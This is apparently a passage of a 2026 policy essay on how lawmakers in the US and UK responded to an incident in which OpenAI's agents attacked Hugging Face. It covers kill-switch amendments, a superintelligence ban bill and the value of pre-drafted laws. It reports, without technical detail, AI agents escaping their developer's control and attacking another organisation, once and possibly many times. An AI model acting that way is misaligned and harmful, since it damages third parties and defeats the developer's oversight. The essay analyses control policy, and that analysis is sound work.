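Dates alone don't reliably show which government actions the attack caused. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's frontier AI law on 6 July. If he had signed the same text three weeks later, it would have looked like a response to the attack. Twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, but legislators had set that date two years earlier. Two California bills, SB 813 on private bodies that would check AI developers and AB 1405 on registering AI auditors, were introduced in early 2025, so the attack could have helped them advance but could not have prompted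 them.

The June federal draft already included mandatory audits, and Roll Call was already describing the "growing ranks" of AI frameworks in Congress. There is no new federal law, so the best evidence is how proposals changed between June and November.

Some proposed changes do address what went wrong. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents and to add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the Democratic leadership, proposed making companies liable for risks from internal development, even if they never intend to release the model. The Kill Switch Act seems to miss that case. The clearest effect of the elixir deaths was a new clause about untested drugs in 1938, and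 something similar may be happening here.

Trahan also revised her bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. This change probably has more to do with the election. She published an outline of the revised bill on 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won the House, when she no longer needed Obernolte's support as much. He had not agreed to the changes.

### Other reasons for the attention

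In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that his resignation post drew more than 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then wrote that he thought the chance of human extinction within a decade was more than 10 per cent. People who had never followed the debate about AI risk learned that AI researchers routinely discuss such estimates.

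This happened seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement, in the same week that Gold reported momentum behind the Senate bill. Neither post announced a new accident. Coxon and Hubinger may have reached a larger audience because of Hugging Face, but people might have been alarmed without it. Hinton had given similar odds for years, so the source of the warning seems to have mattered. Critics suspected the warnings were marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, but telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product would probably not attract them.

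Company leaders were also calling for governments to help supervise AI development, although AP notes that it was unclear how much oversight they would accept. Some of the industry had already supported limits, which made it politically safer for legislators to act. Disasters are usually said to help laws pass by making it embarrassing for an industry to oppose them, so this earlier support makes it harder to attribute the legislators' response to the attack.

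Data centres were a third influence. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. The question combined the two subjects, so a voter whose electricity bill had gone up would give the same answer as one who feared extinction. The September AP-NORC poll, in which most adults said AI was developing too fast, doesn't separate these worries either. Axios points out that Americans had been turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before the extinction debate.

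In his letter to the two leadership candidates, Senator Hickenlooper (2026) wrote about young people who can't find a first job and farmers short of water, alongside the danger of a catastrophic incident. He wanted outside evaluation of AI systems and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement. He didn't mention Hugging Face, but he wrote that Democrats have "a two-year audition" before the presidential election, which gives them a reason to legislate on AI even without an accident.

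The election may matter more than anything else in these months. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. From January they will control which bills get hearings and votes in both chambers. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, so more states may pass frontier AI laws whatever Congress does.

Trump, however, repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI at the United Nations in September, after the attack and the insiders' warnings, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. He can veto any bill. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

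### The November outages

In mid-November Americans experienced six days of disruption that looked much like the failures AI campaigners warn about. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) lists the failures in order. Microsoft's email and messaging services failed on Thursday the 12th. On Friday a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for the longest time since 11 September 2001, and airlines cancelled about 12,500. JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing transactions on Monday. Apple's services and a classified network at the National Security Agency failed on Tuesday.

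Officials and companies blamed the outages on routers, software bugs and maintenance. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, Walker (2026) thought they probably weren't connected. Some experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) found it hard to attribute so many failures in one week to chance and wanted an investigation.

AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages. Senator Mark Warner said that AI lets people find weaknesses in huge numbers of systems at once, so companies must rush repairs on equipment not built for it. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) cites unnamed sources who also linked most of the outages to rushed repairs. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that AI was probably responsible, but Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that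 he was repeating what someone in the technology industry had told him. He also ruled out a cyberattack with "98% certainty".

Politicians mostly responded by asking for explanations. Members of the House questioned officials about the outages at a hearing on 18 November. Schumer wanted a team of intelligence professionals to test the official account and report to Congress by 1 December, and some Republicans demanded briefings too. Van Hollen cited the outages in his AI plan a few days later, which made them part of the argument for regulation.

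AI clearly caused the July attack, but few people outside the companies felt its effects. The outages stranded travellers and kept office workers from their email, but nobody could show that AI had caused them. A single event that AI clearly caused and that many people felt would be a much better test of whether Congress needs a visible harm before it acts.

### Congress in December

The remaining disputes are mostly about power, including whether federal law should override state law. Lieu has said he would reject a federal standard that limits what states can require, and the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would do that in the areas it covers. The technology industry wants one set of rules, which the Senate negotiators' draft would have provided.

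Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, described a possible compromise to a panel on 1 December. He said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states should keep control of matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Keith also reports that Fiefia plans to bring back his own bill on safety plans and incident reports. A strict version of the compromise could leave the federal government in charge of much of that bill's subject, so even one legislator's position does not clearly separate federal from state responsibilities.

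Several senators want a new committee on AI. Luján was the first to propose one, a bipartisan Senate select committee (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper made a similar proposal in November, and Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers, alongside more oversight by existing committees (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Either kind of committee would give Congress the central technology committee that Kornberg and Whitehead found it lacked.

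The people who would lose authority to a select committee on AI are less keen. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Cruz says taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, and Sanders, who is expected to chair the health committee, did not endorse the idea either. Lau and colleagues cite a report that future House committee chairs were lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions. Schumer, whom Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, had not taken a position.

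Van Hollen had promised to pursue basic AI safety legislation within his first 100 days as leader, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). His defeat removed that deadline. Schumer's office says he is preparing an "ambitious AI agenda" with the incoming chairs. Working with the chairs avoids a fight over jurisdiction, but Schumer planned to pass his 2024 roadmap the same way, and it did not become law.

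In November, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which soon had more than two dozen members. They plan to help write bills and to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly. Although a caucus cannot send a bill to the floor, Zelizer found that discussion in a bipartisan caucus increased support for the other party's bills. This caucus will also have members who have thought about an incident before the next one happens. Cruz said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress.

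Congress was closer to agreement on computer chips. Legislators began asking how restricted chips had reached China, and both House leaders, Johnson and Jeffries, supported adding export restrictions to the annual defence bill. Members already had several chip bills to draw on, the defence bill has to pass, and both parties want to stay ahead of China. A safety law for American developers also has plenty of drafts, but it has neither a must-pass bill to carry it nor a goal that both parties share.

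### Attention without a decision

The July attack fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event fairly well. It was sudden, the public and most policymakers learned of it at nearly the same time, and it showed that worse could follow. It fits less well if OpenAI lost control of its agents 80 times, because a focusing event is supposed to be rare. However, DeLeo and colleagues argue that change more often follows a series of events than a single one, and such a series occurred from July to November.

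Concern about AI has not followed the attention cycle Downs described, in which alarm fades as people learn what a solution would require. AI was a bigger issue in November than in July, but new events kept renewing interest, so the underlying cycle is hard to see.

Kingdon's theory fits these events better. By September Congress had a recognised problem and more proposals than it could use, but no majority could agree on one. In Herweg's terms, the agenda window had opened but the decision window had not. The record also fits the explanation that conflict, rather than ignorance, holds Congress back. The election has changed many votes, but Democrats still do not have 60 senators or a president who wants to sign a bill.

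The lack of visible victims probably made delay easier, and some people use it to explain why there is no law. Legislators met the victims of sexual deepfakes and passed a law for them almost unanimously, whereas the Hugging Face incident left no grieving families to testify at a hearing. But background checks failed in the Senate after Sandy Hook, despite the visible victims. The September talks failed because senators who had all agreed to work on catastrophic risk could not agree on the terms of a bill. More suffering might have made them compromise, or made each side more determined to get its own version.

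It is also too early to say that the attack failed to produce a law. Congress passed a law about three months after the thalidomide story broke in America, eight months after the elixir deaths and seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez spill. Seventeen months from 21 July 2026 is late December 2027, near the end of the new Congress's first year. If Congress passes a frontier AI law by then, the Republican votes will be the most informative part of the record, because the midterms cannot explain why a Republican senator who opposed such a law in 2025 voted for it in 2027.

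## Bills and plans prepared in advance

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument for working out policies before anyone in power wants them. In the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, he wrote that "only a crisis—actual or perceived—produces real change" and that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought people like him should keep alternatives to existing policies available until a crisis came.

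Preparing proposals in advance worked for some of Milton Friedman's ideas. He published a case for floating exchange rates in 1953, and the large economies adopted them in 1973 after the system of fixed rates broke down. Congress never adopted his negative income tax, although the Earned Income Tax Credit for low-paid workers is similar in some ways.

Applied to AI, his remark becomes an argument in three steps:

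1. After a crisis, a legislature will pass laws it would otherwise reject, but only for a short time.
2. A workable law takes longer than that to write.
3. Legislators therefore pass what somebody has already written.

The American drug law of 1938 doesn't fit this argument very well. Its supporters already had a bill, but Senator Copeland wrote the clause on new drugs only after the elixir deaths. People who make the argument usually cite the bank rescue of 2008, the consumer finance bureau of 2010 and the Patriot Act of 2001.

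### Three laws and the texts behind them

In April 2008, a month after the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed, the Treasury officials Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel wrote a ten-page memo called the "Break the Glass" plan. They proposed that the Treasury buy $500 billion of mortgage-related assets from banks through auctions. They also set out alternatives, including insuring the assets and buying shares in the banks. The Treasury did not ask Congress for the money then. Swagel explained in *The Financial Crisis: An Inside View* (2009) that the Treasury had no realistic hope of getting the money until conditions were much worse.

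Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. Five days later, the Treasury sent Congress a proposal of about three pages, asking for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets and for its decisions to be exempt from court review. Congress turned this into a much longer bill, which released the money in stages and added court review, an inspector general, an oversight panel and limits on executives' pay. The House still rejected it on 29 September, by 228 to 205. After share prices plunged, both chambers passed a version with extra tax breaks, and President Bush signed it on 3 October, 18 days after Lehman failed.

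The auctions that the memo recommended got into the law, but the Treasury never held them. Eleven days after the signing, it announced that it would instead use $250 billion to buy shares in banks. The law allowed this because Congress had let the Treasury buy almost any financial instrument it considered necessary for stability. Kashkari and Swagel had already thought about share purchases, so their work may have made the change of plan easier.

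The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began as a proposal in a magazine article. In *Unsafe at Any Rate* (2007), Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, complained that the government kept dangerous toasters off the market but not dangerous mortgages. She proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission, modelled on the agency that oversees household goods, to collect data on loans and ban harmful features. President Obama signed the law creating the bureau on 21 July 2010.

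Congress kept Warren's central idea of one agency with the main job of protecting borrowers, but changed much of the design. A single director runs the bureau instead of a commission, the Federal Reserve pays for it, a council of other regulators can overturn its rules by a two-thirds vote, and car dealers are exempt. Congress spent almost two years on the law after Lehman's collapse, with hearings and competing drafts, so lack of time can't explain why it used Warren's idea. The 2008 election, which gave Democrats the presidency and large majorities in Congress, better explains why the law passed. Warren had supplied an idea that was easy to explain, and she kept promoting it.

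The Patriot Act comes closest to Friedman's account. Eight days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Justice Department sent Congress a draft bill with many powers the department had wanted for years. One was wider use of roving wiretaps, which are court orders to tap whatever phone a person uses. Congress had dropped a similar request from an antiterrorism law in 1996. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a narrower bill, but House leaders replaced it overnight with text close to the Senate's. Few members had time to read the new text before they voted. President Bush signed the act on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks.

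Even then, Congress rejected the department's request for the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge. The law instead required the department to charge them or start deportation within seven days. Congress also set many of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005.

Only the bank rescue and the Patriot Act support the claim that legislators use existing text because they are short of time. In both cases, executive officials had prepared the material. They could get a proposal to congressional leaders within days, and they had the president's support. Advocacy groups with a draft AI bill have neither advantage, so the best they can probably expect is a result more like Warren's, in which the idea survives but other people rewrite the details.

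### A power to shut down data centres

A legislature can also pass a standby power before a crisis, so that officials only have to use it when the crisis comes. Amendment NC12 to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the most developed proposal of this kind for AI. Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled it on 18 March 2026 and worked on the text with ControlAI, according to lgonza. Its eleven co-sponsors were seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and one independent.

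UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow the government to make regulations giving the Secretary of State, the senior minister responsible, "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems that it runs. The minister would not have these powers until the government made the regulations, and NC12 would not require it to make them.

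Once the powers existed, the minister could use them in an "AI security or operational emergency", for which there would have to be reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer network.
- An AI system that a data centre runs has caused this or contributed to it, with or without a human directing the system.
- The situation is reasonably likely to cause or contribute to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

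A shutdown under NC12 would not require a formal declaration of emergency or prior approval from Parliament or a judge. Within seven days, the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House. MPs would not have to vote on whether to continue the shutdown, and NC12 sets no end date for it.

The MP for Cowdenbeath and Kirkcaldy, who supported NC12, told the Commons that any operator who received a shutdown order would have an immediate right to a High Court review (Hansard, 2026). But NC12 gives a right to apply to the High Court only when the government uses different powers, such as closing premises because an operator has broken the preparation rules. An operator who objected to the shutdown order would probably have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

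Those preparation rules are the most useful part of NC12. Data centres that train or run AI would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure channel to the minister open and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on what went wrong and fix it before restarting. Britain already has a broad emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations in a grave emergency. Ministers might be able to use the Act to close a data centre, but it would not have made anyone practise doing so beforehand.

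Shutting down a data centre could also do a lot of damage. In the same debate, Sobel quoted the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity" (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The MP for Cowdenbeath and Kirkcaldy, who supported the switches, said they would cost very little compared with a major cyberattack, but she gave no figure, and the larger cost would come from using them. Several other MPs warned that China could use hidden kill switches in buses and industrial equipment. A remote shutdown system for data centres would attract the same attackers, which is presumably why NC12 asks for secure channels. A British switch also could not shut down a model running abroad.

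NC12 has the same gap as some of the American laws and bills, because it covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. If a model still in testing had carried out an attack like July's from a British data centre, it might not have counted as an emergency. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI said the amendment would also help if someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. That seems to overstate the amendment's reach, because a secret development project would usually have no public users and might not have compromised any network yet.

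ControlAI also says, in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that NC12 could become the first law to define superintelligence. The wording it quotes comes from a list of subjects that the government would have to report on every six months. Ministers would therefore have to discuss superintelligence regularly, which may be worthwhile, but no power or offence depends on that wording.

MPs debated NC12 on 16 June 2026. They voted on three other amendments, which all failed, and then passed the bill without a vote on NC12, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Five weeks later, OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Sobel's PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, cited the attack and asked the House of Lords to take up NC12. Sobel had a finished text, a real incident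 and a bill still before Parliament, which is close to what Friedman's argument calls for, but the government still rejected the power.

The UK government proposed a standby power of its own in amendments published on 4 September in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee* (2026). The power would let ministers tell important organisations to stop using a supplier's goods or services if these could threaten national security. Ministers would first have to name the kinds of organisation in regulations that both Houses approve, with a separate procedure for urgent cases. The wording appears broad enough to cover an AI company's model. A minister could perhaps tell a water company to stop using a dangerous model, but the order would apply only to that company, and everyone else could keep using the model.

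### A bill to ban superintelligence

ControlAI's other British draft, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, is much more ambitious. ControlAI wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to *UK ASI Draft Bill*. One version dates from May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September.

The main difficulty in banning superintelligence is defining it. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines it as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't specify how intelligent the system must be. It is a sensible description of what people fear, but no developer could safely check whether a system meets it, so most of the bill deals with warning signs, which it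 calls precursors.

The precursors include computing power, four skills and one kind of research. The skills are breaking into computers, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons, all without meaningful human direction. The research is using largely autonomous AI to develop better AI. The Home Secretary could add to each list by regulation. Large suppliers of computing power would have to keep records of their customers, and developers would have to take precautions against improving those skills.

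Under the draft, anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence, or facilitated its development, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would normally have to order the model destroyed. Deliberately making a model materially better at any of the four skills counts as facilitation, and good intentions are no defence. A firm that trains AI to test its customers' security might therefore risk the same maximum sentence as someone trying to build superintelligence. The precautions also extend to abilities that could carry over into the four skills. Programming skill helps in finding security holes, so the rules might limit how well a British model could write ordinary software.

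The draft also contains an emergency power, which differs from NC12 in several ways.

| | NC12 | Emergency direction in the superintelligence bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | AI has helped to compromise a network, with a risk of catastrophe | A precursor skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to UK security |
| Who decides | The Secretary of State | The Home Secretary |
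| Possible orders | Shut down a data centre or its AI systems | Stop or change an activity, stop using a system or computing power, or take other necessary steps |
| Models still in testing | Mostly not covered | Covered |
| Time limit | None | Six months, renewable |
| Account to Parliament | Within seven days | Before any renewal |

The superintelligence bill would have suited the July attack better, if OpenAI had been running its tests in Britain. Under it, the Home Secretary could have acted on a model's growing hacking ability before the model attacked anyone. But the draft has weaker safeguards against misuse of this power, because its emergency section doesn't require anything to be put before Parliament during the first six months. Combining the bill's trigger with NC12's seven-day report would have been better than either proposal alone.

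The government would also have six months to prepare emergency plans for the police, armed forces, intelligence services and essential services, and would have to test them every six months. Ministers could do this without the rest of the bill. Another section would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban, because making the work an offence in Britain would not stop it elsewhere. Sobel admitted in his PoliticsHome article that the bill might not produce an international agreement. He also pointed out that Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Campaigners can prepare for that opportunity without waiting for a disaster.

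MPs often propose private members' bills like this one to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). On the day Sobel introduced his bill, the government said it would not support a ban but was considering narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI but is 'exploring' targeted*). If ministers propose their own measures, they would find it easier to borrow the bill's parts on monitoring computing power and emergency planning than its life sentences.

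### Treaties, emergency plans and shared text

Some groups have drafted rules for the whole world. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), Miotti and several co-authors set out a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, first through national rules and then through international institutions. Several of its ideas, including restrictions on AI that improves AI, reappear in the British bill, which was introduced in Parliament two years later. The Sanders–Casar bill also bans precursors to superintelligence, though it isn't clear how much its sponsors took from ControlAI's American draft.

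The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored runs above 10^22. Anyone who owned more than a small cluster of advanced AI chips would have to move them to places that inspectors could monitor. The threshold for the ban is a hundredth of the 10^26 operations at which laws in California, New York and Illinois apply, and the ban would cover models less powerful than ones that millions of people already use. No government has come close to accepting these terms, but the draft is useful because it shows diplomats what inspectors would need to see, which is hard to work out from a general call for a treaty.

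Emergency plans require less from legislators than bills do. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, examines how American agencies would detect and respond to three kinds of AI threat, including loss of control. In 2025, RAND Europe published advice on how to detect a loss-of-control incident, whom to alert and how to contain it. An agency can follow much of this advice under its existing powers. For example, it can decide who phones whom and run an exercise without waiting for a policy window. On 2 June 2026, Sobel made a similar case for planning when he named AI and data centres as one of two kinds of emergency for which Britain should prepare (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026)).

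New York state legislator Alex Bores set up a private group, "Frontier AI Legislators", on the messaging app Signal. Its nine members, from seven states, share and adapt bill text and compare what lobbyists tell them, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy*. Monique Priestley of Vermont said the group made her less afraid to take on bills that attract heavy lobbying, since often only one or two people in a state legislature work on AI.

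The group also advised Bores on what to leave out of New York's RAISE Act. He and his co-sponsor thought its section on outside audits had become too weak, and members from other states worried that companies would treat it as the most any state could ask for, so the sponsors saved audits for another bill. Illinois later passed a law requiring audits, which fits that plan, although Axios doesn't show that the group's advice caused it. The group has no Republican members, which limits how far its wording can spread and could make a shared text look partisan.

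None of this sharing required a crisis. Other states, for example, were already copying California's SB 53 before the summer's incidents. An enacted law is probably the most persuasive kind of prepared text, because legislators elsewhere can see that a governor signed it and that companies are complying.

### Is it worth writing a draft nobody wants yet?

People have mostly forgotten the drafts that nobody used, unlike the "Break the Glass" memo, which they remember because Congress passed a rescue. One such draft is the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, in which Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed a new authority to oversee AI. His first version passed the Lords in 2024 but died when the government called an election. He introduced it again on 4 March 2025, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no later stage.

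Suppose 40 groups have draft AI laws ready, and a crisis leads to a single law based on one of them. Someone looking back would conclude that preparation works every time. But each group had, on average, a 1 in 40 chance. The value of writing a draft is roughly

*p* × (*B* − *b*) − *c*

where *p* is the chance that legislators use it, *B* the benefit of the resulting law, *b* the benefit of whatever they would have passed otherwise, and *c* the cost of preparing it. A small *p* may be acceptable, because a few staff and a lawyer cost little compared with the effects of a national law. The harder number to estimate is *B* − *b*. Government lawyers can write quickly when they have to, as the Treasury did in September 2008, so the draft has to be better than theirs. If it is worse, *B* − *b* is negative and the group would have done more good by staying at home.

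Drafts also age, and computing thresholds age fastest. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continues, a developer can match the abilities of a model trained with *T* operations, *t* months later, with only

*T* × 2^(−*t*/8)

operations. After two years, a model with an eighth of the computing power would be as capable. Someone who chose 10^26 in 2024 to catch a particular danger would therefore need about 1.25 × 10^25 by 2026. The estimate is uncertain, with a likely range for the halving time of 5 to 14 months, which gives anything from a 3-fold to a 28-fold drop over two years.

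Drafters can let an agency change the computing power threshold, as the European Commission can, or define the danger by what a system can do, as the superintelligence bill does. But an agency under political pressure might raise the threshold instead of lowering it, and a developer can measure computing power much more easily than it can tell whether its model could defeat the police. A draft updated every year would need less of this flexibility, though few groups get money to maintain old bills.

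The Patriot Act is the usual example of what can go wrong when legislators rush to pass a bill prepared in advance. In 2013 newspapers revealed that the National Security Agency had used the Act's section on business records to collect data on the phone calls of most Americans. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the section did not authorise this collection. The Act's expiry dates gave less protection than they seemed to, because Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent in 2006.

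Supporters of early drafting can fairly reply that haste is the problem, and that publishing a draft gives people time to find mistakes. In the May version of ControlAI's bill, for example, the section that sets fines for ignoring the precautions cites the wrong subsection, one about the Home Secretary's duty to review an assessment. Such an error is easy to fix, and the drafters may have fixed it before September, but in an 18-day rush it might have become law. This reply applies only to public drafts, and an office that keeps its bill secret to surprise its opponents gives up most of the benefit. The Treasury memo was secret, and so is the text from the Senate's AI safety talks.

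A government might use standby powers too readily. According to Hansard, NC12's supporter mentioned during the debate that the Trump administration had just used export controls to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. She meant this as evidence of how dangerous the models were, but it also shows how much a government can do with a broad existing power, and that people in allied countries may have no say. A short time limit and a vote in Parliament would reduce the risk of abuse without slowing the first response.

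Companies, like campaigners, can prepare bills in advance. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity reported that, over eight years, American state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills. Industry and conservative groups wrote many of the model bills. More than 2,100 of the copied bills, about one in five, became law, compared with 12 per cent of state AI bills in 2025. The higher rate may partly reflect that groups with a model bill can choose the states where it is most likely to pass. The American Legislative Exchange Council, one of the main producers of model bills, has a model "Right to Compute Act" that would make it harder for states to restrict computing and AI.

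Safety groups need their own drafts ready, because otherwise legislators will have only the industry's text after an accident. But if both sides have a bill, preparation no longer gives either one an advantage in a crisis, and the result depends again on votes and influence. Both sides had bills in Congress by September 2026, so another draft would have helped only if it offered a compromise that nobody had written down.

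A solution prepared in advance may also be the wrong one, as Kingdon expected. The Patriot Act contains both good and bad examples. The act helped intelligence officers and criminal investigators share information, and the official inquiry into the September 11 attacks later found that poor sharing had been a serious failure. It also let investigators search a property and tell the owner later, but in 2013 fewer than 1 in 100 requests for such warrants concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs.

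Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 was less controversial. After a 2016 exercise, civil servants had drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. They adapted it when COVID-19 arrived, which saved time on problems the two diseases had in common, and Parliament passed it in six days. The act helped the health service bring back retired staff and let courts hold hearings by video. But ministers ordered the first lockdown in England under a public health law from 1984, because it gave them broader powers than anyone had planned for.

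Drafters of AI bills could start with what investigators will need after almost any incident, whether the cause is a criminal, a careless test or a model that escaped its developer's control. Investigators will nearly always need records of what the model did, a company contact who answers at night and the power to inspect the computers involved. Rules on a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, are less likely to apply to the incident that occurs. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a sponsor with a finished biology bill would be tempted to add a few lines on hacking and present it as a response.
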